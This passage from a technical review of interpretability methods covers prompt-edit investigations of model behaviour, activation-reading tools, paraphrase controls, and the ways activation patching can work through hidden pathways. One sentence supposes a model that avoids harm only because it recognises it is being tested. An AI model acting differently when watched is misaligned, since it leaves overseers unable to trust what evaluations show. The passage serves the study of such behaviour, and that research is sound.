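
The error is common with `upper` and `lower`, so it doesn't require the exact words `max` and `min`. But the error rate is 30 points lower than with the original names, so familiarity may explain part of the effect. Keeping `max` and `min` but writing the same arithmetic in an unusual way would test this further. The investigator also classed the last hypothesis in the table as refuted, which is too strong because asking for bugs halved the error rate.

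A response counts as "no" on the yes-or-no question if it states the right range, but also if it states no range at all. The names `a` and `b` don't suggest a range, so Gemma may have mentioned one less often, which could also explain the difference. To check, the investigator could add "What values can randomNum(10, 2) return?" to both versions of the prompt, so that every response has to give a range. If the names mislead Gemma, a large difference between the two versions should remain.

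### Safeguards and their costs

CHIVE sets the yes-or-no question before the first edit and keeps it unchanged, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour after seeing the results, and the rates for different edits are comparable. However, the answers can't show a change nobody anticipated, such as a different mistake.

To test other methods, Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard everything in between. With 30 responses per prompt and rates near one half, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 13 points, so a single cut-off at 30 would often give the wrong label. But discarding the middle range also excludes moderate effects. In the randomNum investigation,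 it would exclude the change to `upper` and `lower` (30 points) and the request to find bugs (44 points), which are among the most informative edits. If a behaviour occurs in only 30% of responses, even an edit that eliminates it would be excluded.

They then filter the claims. A judge model that isn't shown the result flags edits that changed more than one thing, which is easy to do by accident in a long prompt. To catch effects that depend on exact wording, another agent receives a description of the edit's intent, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and makes a new edit from it. If the effect doesn't recur, they drop the claim. Each of these filters keeps about 90% of claims. A stricter filter removes explanations that a judge rates as too vague. It is meant for cases such as when a trivial rewording changes the name of a story's heroine from "Sarah" to "Anna".

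| Stage | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 1,408 | 1,320 | 1,268 |
| Claims | 4,433 | 4,041 | 3,972 |
| Concrete enough, with equal numbers of true and false | 1,637 | 1,870 | 1,309 |
| Effect recurs with new wording | 1,433 | 1,666 | 1,173 |
| Only one thing changed | 1,294 | 1,497 | 1,076 |

Between 27% and 37% of the claims survive filtering, though some of the loss comes from balancing true and false claims. An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator model, and a full run costs about $3,300. The filters also make the models look more orderly than they are. If a model's answer depends on trivial wording, that dependence is part of its behaviour, even if no simple explanation captures it.

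### Predicting the result without running the edit

Karvonen and colleagues used the surviving claims to test tools that read a model's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim, and had it estimate the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

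None of the tools helped the predictor tell true claims from false ones. For Gemma-3-27B, the chance that it rated a true claim above a false one was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 did no better with tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly named the cause in only three.

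In one example, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder described famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

The test favours reading the conversation, because CHIVE finds causes by editing the prompt, where a reader can see them. The tools were also only allowed to read activations, so the result doesn't cover activation patching, which would have come close to running the experiment itself. In a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers argues that activation-reading tools are most likely to help where prompt edits can't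 identify the cause. For instance, a model may refrain from harm because it recognises a test, and researchers may be unable to write a version realistic enough to avoid being recognised.

Even so, the result weakens causal claims that rest only on these tools. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such claims as suggestive and point out that most published case studies don't check how much a reader could have worked out from the conversation alone.

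They also trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour. It improved until it predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, so the training provided no evidence that Qwen was using private knowledge of its own workings.

### Behaviour and internal computation

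Karvonen and colleagues explicitly limit CHIVE's explanations to behaviour, excluding the model's internal computation. Renaming the parameters shows that Gemma's answer depends on the names, but not whether Gemma works out the correct range internally and then overrides it, or never works it out. The drop from 26 errors to 1 is consistent with both possibilities.

A successful edit gives researchers a useful pair of prompts for studying the mechanism. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) keeps the response fixed and trains a small module to alter the residual stream at one layer, so that a run on one prompt gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as a run on the other. Researchers can then remove the module's changes at selected tokens to see which changes matter. The module may still learn changes that produce the new behaviour but differ from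 those the prompt edit causes.

### What tight restrictions on edits can hide

An investigator that makes only small edits stays close to the original text but may miss the change that matters. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, measured this with reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models to produce better ones. They took pairs of responses to the same question and had GPT-4o make the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better in each of 15 respects, such as clarity, harmlessness and relevance. Each time, GPT-4o first picked out the relevant words and then rewrote the response.

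The study compared three editing prompts on three measures. The strict prompt allowed GPT-4o to change only the chosen words, the middle one told it to focus its changes around those words, and the free one set no limit. Counterfactual coverage is the share of comparisons in which at least one rewrite of each response reversed the preference. Unchanged coverage is the share in which at least one rewrite of each response left the preference the same. Variety is the average difference in meaning between rewrites of the same response.

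| Responses | Editing prompt | Counterfactual coverage | Unchanged coverage | Distance in wording | Distance in meaning | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Strict | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| | Middle | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| | Free | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness | Strict | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| | Middle | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
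| | Free | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Long answers | Strict | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| | Middle | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | Free | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The strict prompt kept the wording closest to the original on all three datasets, but it had the lowest counterfactual coverage and the least variety. The loss of coverage is clearest for harmlessness. For long answers, the difference between the strict and middle prompts is smaller than the variation between repeated samples.

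Removing the limit didn't solve the problem. On the helpfulness data, the free prompt reversed preferences no more often than the middle one, and unchanged coverage fell to 0.13. If almost every rewrite reverses the preference, a researcher can't tell which qualities affect the reward model's preference. These distances also measure only closeness to the original response, not naturalness, so a one-word change that produces nonsense can count as closer than a fluent but heavy rewrite.

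The broad search suggested a hypothesis that a very small edit could test. Some reward models had given a response a higher score after GPT-4o made it rude. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 evasive responses, such as "What do you mean?", and compared them with versions that added "the hell". One small reward model scored the rude version higher 75% of the time, while the best of the larger models did so 15% of the time.

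Restricting edits can lower their success rate more when a model has to guess which edit will work. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to predict a person's income bracket from age and education, then to edit those details so that their prediction would change. On average, 97% of the edits worked. When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would work, the figure fell to 36%, because they usually changed too little. Mayne and colleagues had run each model on all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew which edits would have worked. An investigator that runs each edit, as CHIVE does, can try a larger one if the first fails.

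### Comparing an edit with harmless rewordings

When an edit changes the output, the cause may be its meaning, the change in wording or the randomness of sampling. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, provide a test for randomness. They collect $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the edited one, and score the similarity in meaning of pairs of answers. This gives a set $P_0$ of similarities among the original answers and a set $P_1$ of similarities between original and edited answers. The size of the effect is

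$$T = \mathrm{JSD}(P_0, P_1)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and, measured in bits, 1 if they don't overlap. The researchers then shuffle the data many times to see how often chance gives a value at least as large.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar shuffled the similarity scores in 2024, but those scores aren't independent, because each answer contributes to many of them. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), they shuffle the answers instead and recompute the scores. If $c$ of $B$ shuffles give a value at least as large as the value from the unshuffled answers, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$.

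Suppose a prompt describes a patient and the model answers either "see a doctor" or "stay at home". Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. All four answers to the original prompt are "see a doctor". After a researcher changes the patient's sex, all four new answers are "stay at home". Every similarity in $P_0$ is 1 and every similarity in $P_1$ is 0, so $T = 1$. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value this high. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

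The patient's sex may still not be the reason, because any change in wording might have had the same effect. To check, the researcher writes 19 rewordings of the original prompt that keep its meaning, each changing about as many words as the real edit, and calculates $T$ for each. If none of them reaches 1, the real edit ranks first out of 20. An edit no different from a rewording would rank first one time in 20, so the p-value is 0.05. If four rewordings also reach 1, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 19), or 0.25, and there is little evidence that sex matters more than phrasing.

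Harmless rewordings often change answers. Rauba and colleagues applied their 2024 test to paraphrases and found a significant change for 5% of them with GPT-3.5, about what chance would produce, but for 25% with Llama-3.1-8B. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing a patient's gender altered DeepSeek-R1's answers to 14.9% of 919 medical questions. Paraphrasing one sentence altered 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

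They also repeated an earlier study of how two Llama models respond to patients' gender and writing style. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases. The paraphrases had to match the size of the edit, because rewording more of the text changed more answers. On one question, 6% of answers changed when 5% of the text was reworded, and 14% changed when 60% was reworded.

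Finding that gender swaps change answers no more often than paraphrases do doesn't prove that gender has no effect. The repeated study used only 100 patient descriptions, and paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning can make the comparison too strict. Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female consistently shifted the model towards "nurse", lowering the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Paraphrases can shift answers either way, so a researcher who expects a bias in one direction should test for that direction.

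CHIVE doesn't compare its edits with matched rewordings, but its unsuccessful edits partly serve the same purpose. Cutting a 50-line script down to its randomNum function changed the error rate by about 6 points, while renaming two parameters changed it by 83. General sensitivity to wording is therefore a poor explanation of the renaming result, though it could explain more of a smaller effect.

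## When an edit or patch creates unnatural internal states

CHIVE changes only the text, so every internal state it produces comes from running the model on some prompt. Activation patching can combine activations from two ordinary prompts into a state that no single prompt would produce.

### How two natural states make an unnatural one

Grant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circle. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, and its natural values all lie on or inside a circle of radius $r$ around zero. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on the circle. Copying the first number of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$, about 41% further out than the furthest natural activations.

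There is a proof that, for nearly every shape the region of natural activations could have, swapping numbers between natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Swaps always stay inside the region only if every combination of the individual values is also natural. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Whenever the value of one number limits what another can be, some swap will land outside the region.

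A patch can avoid this by copying a layer's activations at every position. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this gives exactly the output of the other prompt, because all later computation depends on those activations. The resulting state is natural, but researchers learn nothing from it that they wouldn't learn by running the other prompt. To locate a mechanism, they have to copy only part of the state, which mixes activations from the two prompts.

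Grant and colleagues measured the shift caused by three common methods in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching takes the average activations for two groups of prompts and adds the difference between them to an activation.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which directions in activation space to copy between runs, so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

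With all three, the Earth Mover's Distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the distance between two natural samples. Activations shifted even when the interventions usually produced the intended answer, so the shift could not be detected from accuracy.

### Harmless and harmful shift

A shift is harmless, in the simplest case, if later computation ignores it. If $\psi$ stands for that computation and $X$ for the natural activations, a shift $v$ is harmless when

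$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

Grant and colleagues call a shift "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention.

They construct a small network to show how this can happen. Four numbers feed into three units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is high enough. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the class averages to each class B input to turn it into class A. The last row of the table, calculated from the same weights, is the average of the two class A inputs.

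| Input to the three units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either class B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the class A inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who saw only the score would think the patch had reproduced how the network recognises class A.

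Grant and colleagues then move the patched states to the nearest point between the states of natural class A inputs. The score falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the patch had worked only because it was unnatural. But the nearest point is the average in the last row, which the network doesn't classify as class A either. The correction also cancels the second patch, which worked through a unit that class A inputs activate. Averages of natural states can be unnatural, so this projection can't distinguish a good patch from a bad one here.

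Whether a shift does harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The first patch is good evidence that adding this vector makes the network answer "A", which may be enough for someone who wants to control the model, but it is poor evidence about how the network normally recognises class A. A shift that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer. Researchers sometimes deliberately cause a shift in a direction they think the model ignores, to check that it does.

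A shift can also look harmless only because the researcher tested too few contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a class C, which the network outputs when a separate context value is high enough. The threshold is at least 1.25 for natural inputs, but drops to 0.75 after the first patch. At a context value of 0.5, the patch appears to work as intended, but at 1 it makes the network output C, which natural inputs from either of the original classes would not do. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in many contexts, but acknowledge that nobody can test them all.

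### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a way for DAS to go wrong even when it copies just one direction. If $h$ is the activation in the current run, $h'$ the activation in the other run and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$\hat{h} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The patch reads the difference between the runs along $v$ and writes it back along $v$. It can therefore combine a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, with an unrelated dormant direction, which would affect later layers but never varies between prompts. If $v$ points halfway between them, the patch reads a difference from the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one.

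Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (always 0), and the third carries the signal. Suppose $x$ is 1 in the current run and 5 in the run we patch from, so the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching the third number gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two axes gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, even though the third number hasn't changed.

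Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They used DAS to learn a direction for this information in each of two places at the end of the sentence: inside the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0), which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction. In the MLP, this is the part that the output weights cancel. In the residual stream, they treated the part that the name movers don't read as disconnected. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the two names, where 100% means that the difference fell to zero.

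| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole activation had almost none. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, the effect of patching the direction barely depended on its disconnected part. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

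The MLP result could also mean that the MLP contains two groups of directions that both carry the name's position but cancel each other, and that the patch merely separated them. Makelov and colleagues accept that their data allow this but find it implausible. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the direction's existence is weak evidence of what the MLP learned. They also expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that exchange information, and it would be odd if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

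They found similar directions in GPT-2 XL for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Rewriting an MLP's weights to change a fact has nearly the same effect as intervening along one direction. A rewrite can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, by opening a route that the model wasn't using.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, including some that the next layer ignores, so a good direction will usually have a disconnected part too. In the copying network, even the direction of the third number, $(0, 0, 1)$, which carries the signal, has one. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, a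 fifth of the original effect, so the test would count the signal's own direction as illusory.

The result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a patch along the remaining direction, which requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length changes the output all the way to 5, so the genuine direction passes. Rescaling therefore makes the loss smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues say. But the illusory direction passes too. Only one direction affects a single output, so what remains of the illusory direction points the same way as what remains of the genuine one. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine direction keeps 20%. The copying network is therefore no use for checking whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there.

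Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this in part. Several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently removes half of the logit difference matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone. The objection is stronger for the factual recall experiment, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it only had to produce one particular answer.

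The two groups disagree more about what to call the result than about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching the residual stream direction changed the model's preferred name 70% of the time, while patching the MLP direction changed it 4% of the time. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the name's position, as Makelov and colleagues also believe.

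Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general explanation for learned directions that outperform the whole activation. They prove that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. By this rule, the rest of GPT-2's MLP would have an effect of about −55 percentage points. The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to select such parts. On film reviews, a direction learned just before the output of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as switching the whole input did. Across 14 models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input instead.

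If a direction found by DAS has a larger effect than the whole activation, that is therefore not evidence that DAS has isolated a concept well. It doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway either, because the residual stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%), and both groups consider that direction sound.

### Training patches to stay closer to natural states

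Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations near natural ones. For each patch, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the properties the patch should produce, and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. The penalty on the patched activation $\hat{h}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h}\cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert\hat{h}\rVert\,\lVert h_{CL}\rVert}$$

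The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. A weight $\epsilon$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to producing the right output.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. A version of the penalty replaced the usual objective and applied only to the directions carrying the relevant variables. On an artificial task with ten classes, this version reduced the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% either way. The penalty gave better results when DAS was trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, differences in shift accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

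That is a practical reason to prefer smaller shifts, at least on artificial data. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike, and Grant and colleagues warn that a small shift can still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty's target is also an average of natural activations, and in their three-unit network such an average was a state the network did not recognise. Finally, the penalty requires inputs with exactly the right combination of properties, which Grant and colleagues had to generate specially for the large model.

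### Hidden pathways with a known answer

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so nobody can check a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by building hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot \tilde{x} - b), \qquad b = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} u\cdot\tilde{x} + \delta$$

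where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to an MLP layer after the patch, $u$ is a chosen direction, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The threshold $b$ is slightly higher than any value that the benchmark prompts $\mathcal{D}$ produce. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and the model's answers don't change, but a patch that pushes the activation a little too far can switch it on.

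They planted 24 units at a time, in four kinds of pathway. "Silent" pathways use new units. "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron harder than usual, and "distributed" pathways do the same to 64 neurons. "In-range" pathways act on 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, location and pathway. The two main tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". The interventions included full patches, mean-difference patches of varying strength and several kinds of DAS. An intervention succeeds if the model gives the answer that belongs to the other prompt. If switching off the planted pathways then reverses the decision, the intervention succeeded by the wrong route.

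The next table shows how well three measures separate wrong-route successes from genuine ones. Each figure is the chance that a wrong-route success scores higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping test | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
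| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was of little use for telling genuine successes from wrong-route ones. On the "he" or "she" task, its score was below 0.5 for every model and pathway, so wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A researcher who discarded the most unusual patches would have discarded mostly good evidence. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions, distance was better at identifying interventions that relied mainly on a planted pathway, with scores from 0.53 to 0.84. It loses that value among successful interventions, which are the ones researchers cite as evidence.

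Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway pushing towards the expected answer lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Their design makes this likely, because they set the thresholds just above the natural maximum. The benchmark can't show how often real models behave like this, but it does show that closeness to natural states doesn't validate a result by itself. Distance doesn't by itself invalidate one either, as the three-unit network and the disconnected directions show.

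### Testing the computation after the patch

Liu and Chen's own method looks at what happens after the patch. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron, at the final position, across natural runs that give the same answer as the patched run, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. It then repeats the patched run and moves any neuron outside its range back to the nearest limit, one layer at a time. If $LD$ is the logit difference in the patched run and $LD_\Pi$ is the logit difference with this clamping, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution is

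$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_\Pi)\big)}{\mathrm{median}_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\,|LD(x)|}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patched run has a logit difference of 3, clamping reduces it to 0.5, and natural runs typically have a difference of 2.5 in either direction. The score is (3 − 0.5)/2.5 = 1, which means that activity outside the natural range added as much to the patched run's logit difference as the full size of a typical natural difference. If clamping leaves the difference at 3, the score is 0. A shift that doesn't affect later neurons also scores 0, however large it is.

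The test works well when individual neurons leave their natural range, but this is partly by design. A silent unit's natural range is exactly zero, so clamping the unit to that range is almost the same as switching off the pathway, which is how Liu and Chen define a wrong-route success. They regard the first three kinds of pathway as a sanity check for this reason.

On in-range pathways, which are the real test, the clamping scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Liu and Chen got better results by projecting each layer's activation onto a region fitted to its 30 nearest natural neighbours before clamping. This raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and to 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B on verb agreement. For "he" or "she", it gave only 0.48 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 on GPT-2 small. None of the methods they tried reliably detects unnatural combinations of natural-looking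 values.

The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention. Clamping is itself an intervention, and later layers may compensate for it. Exact scores were sensitive to small differences between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 to 66 and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

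### Searching for a patch that works

Full patches copy whatever the other run contains, but DAS searches for a direction that produces the desired answer, and its usual objective does not favour the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the first three kinds. On the "he" or "she" task, the planted pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. For verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

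In GPT-2 small, they added a penalty for unnatural activity in later MLP layers. On the "he" or "she" task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. DAS still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% without the penalty. The penalty helped only when a natural route was available. When they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the signal, it succeeded less often with the penalty, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways.

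These results come from models in which Liu and Chen had planted pathways. In the same four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions had a clamping score above 1 for any model or task when they used full patches, mean-difference patches or ordinary DAS. They also tested a restricted DAS that excluded the direction ordinary DAS had found and the single direction in which activations vary most. Even with this restriction, none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B scored above 1. The signal probably extends beyond those two directions, so DAS could still find a genuine route.

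Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on "he" or "she" scored above 1. All 59 involved patches at the last token, where full patches produced no such cases and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. These cases are candidates for hidden pathways in an unmodified model, but Liu and Chen can't confirm them because the model has no planted pathway to switch off.

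The low rates elsewhere indicate that standard patches on these tasks seldom depend on neurons with unnatural values, but the patches could still depend on unnatural combinations of values. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 detected 80% to 94% of patches that succeeded by the wrong route when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when the pathway stayed in range.

### Replacing a component with the best constant

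Researchers often test a component by removing it. As with removing a word, this means putting something else in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes two ways a replacement can lower performance. The replacement deletes the component's information about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It may also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. For example, if an attention head normally signals "avoid John", a value from another prompt may signal "avoid Alice". This conflicts with the model's other information about the prompt and can produce activations unlike any in training.

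To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the component with a trained constant, as the paper's factual recall experiment did with the subject's embeddings. Here the constant is the one that keeps the model's output as close as possible to the original:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[L(M_A(X, a),\, M(X))\big]$$

$M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(X, a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. Gradient descent finds the constant $a$, usually starting from the component's average activation.

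No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement chooses among constants, so its expected loss is the average of theirs. If three equally likely constants give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, choosing among them at random gives an expected loss of 0.5, so always using the first is better. The paper concludes that if replacing a component with zero, its average or a value from a random prompt does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

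That extra damage was large in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The table compares the best constant with other replacements for individual attention heads and MLP layers. The paired prompts are copies of each sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Loss with the best constant, as a share of this method's loss (median) | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
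| Average activation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Activation from a paired prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing a typical component's output with the best constant avoided about nine tenths of the loss caused by setting it to zero. Using this constant also gave the ranking of components closest to the one from paired prompts, without the need to write the pairs.

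A component can still matter when optimal ablation gives a low loss, because the constant can supply anything the component does in the same way on every prompt. Optimal ablation, like word swaps, would miss a head that only signals the need for a recipient. The method measures how much the model relies on what varies between prompts, whereas setting the head to zero would reveal its constant contribution.

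Optimal ablation does not guarantee a natural state either. The paper acknowledges that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value may convey some information to the model. The constant is chosen only to make the output agree with the original, so it can lie far from any natural activation. Training could even find a value that restores the output through a hidden pathway, much as DAS did in Liu and Chen's altered models. Their clamping test could check for this.

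The risk is greater for whole circuits, where researchers train constants to replace everything outside the circuit while choosing which connections to keep. For indirect object circuits with 1,000 connections, this gave 32% lower loss than using activations from paired prompts and 88% lower loss than using activations from random prompts. The paper presents this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier methods suggested. But the circuit and its trained constants produce the low loss together, and some of those constants may supply information that the full model computes in another way.
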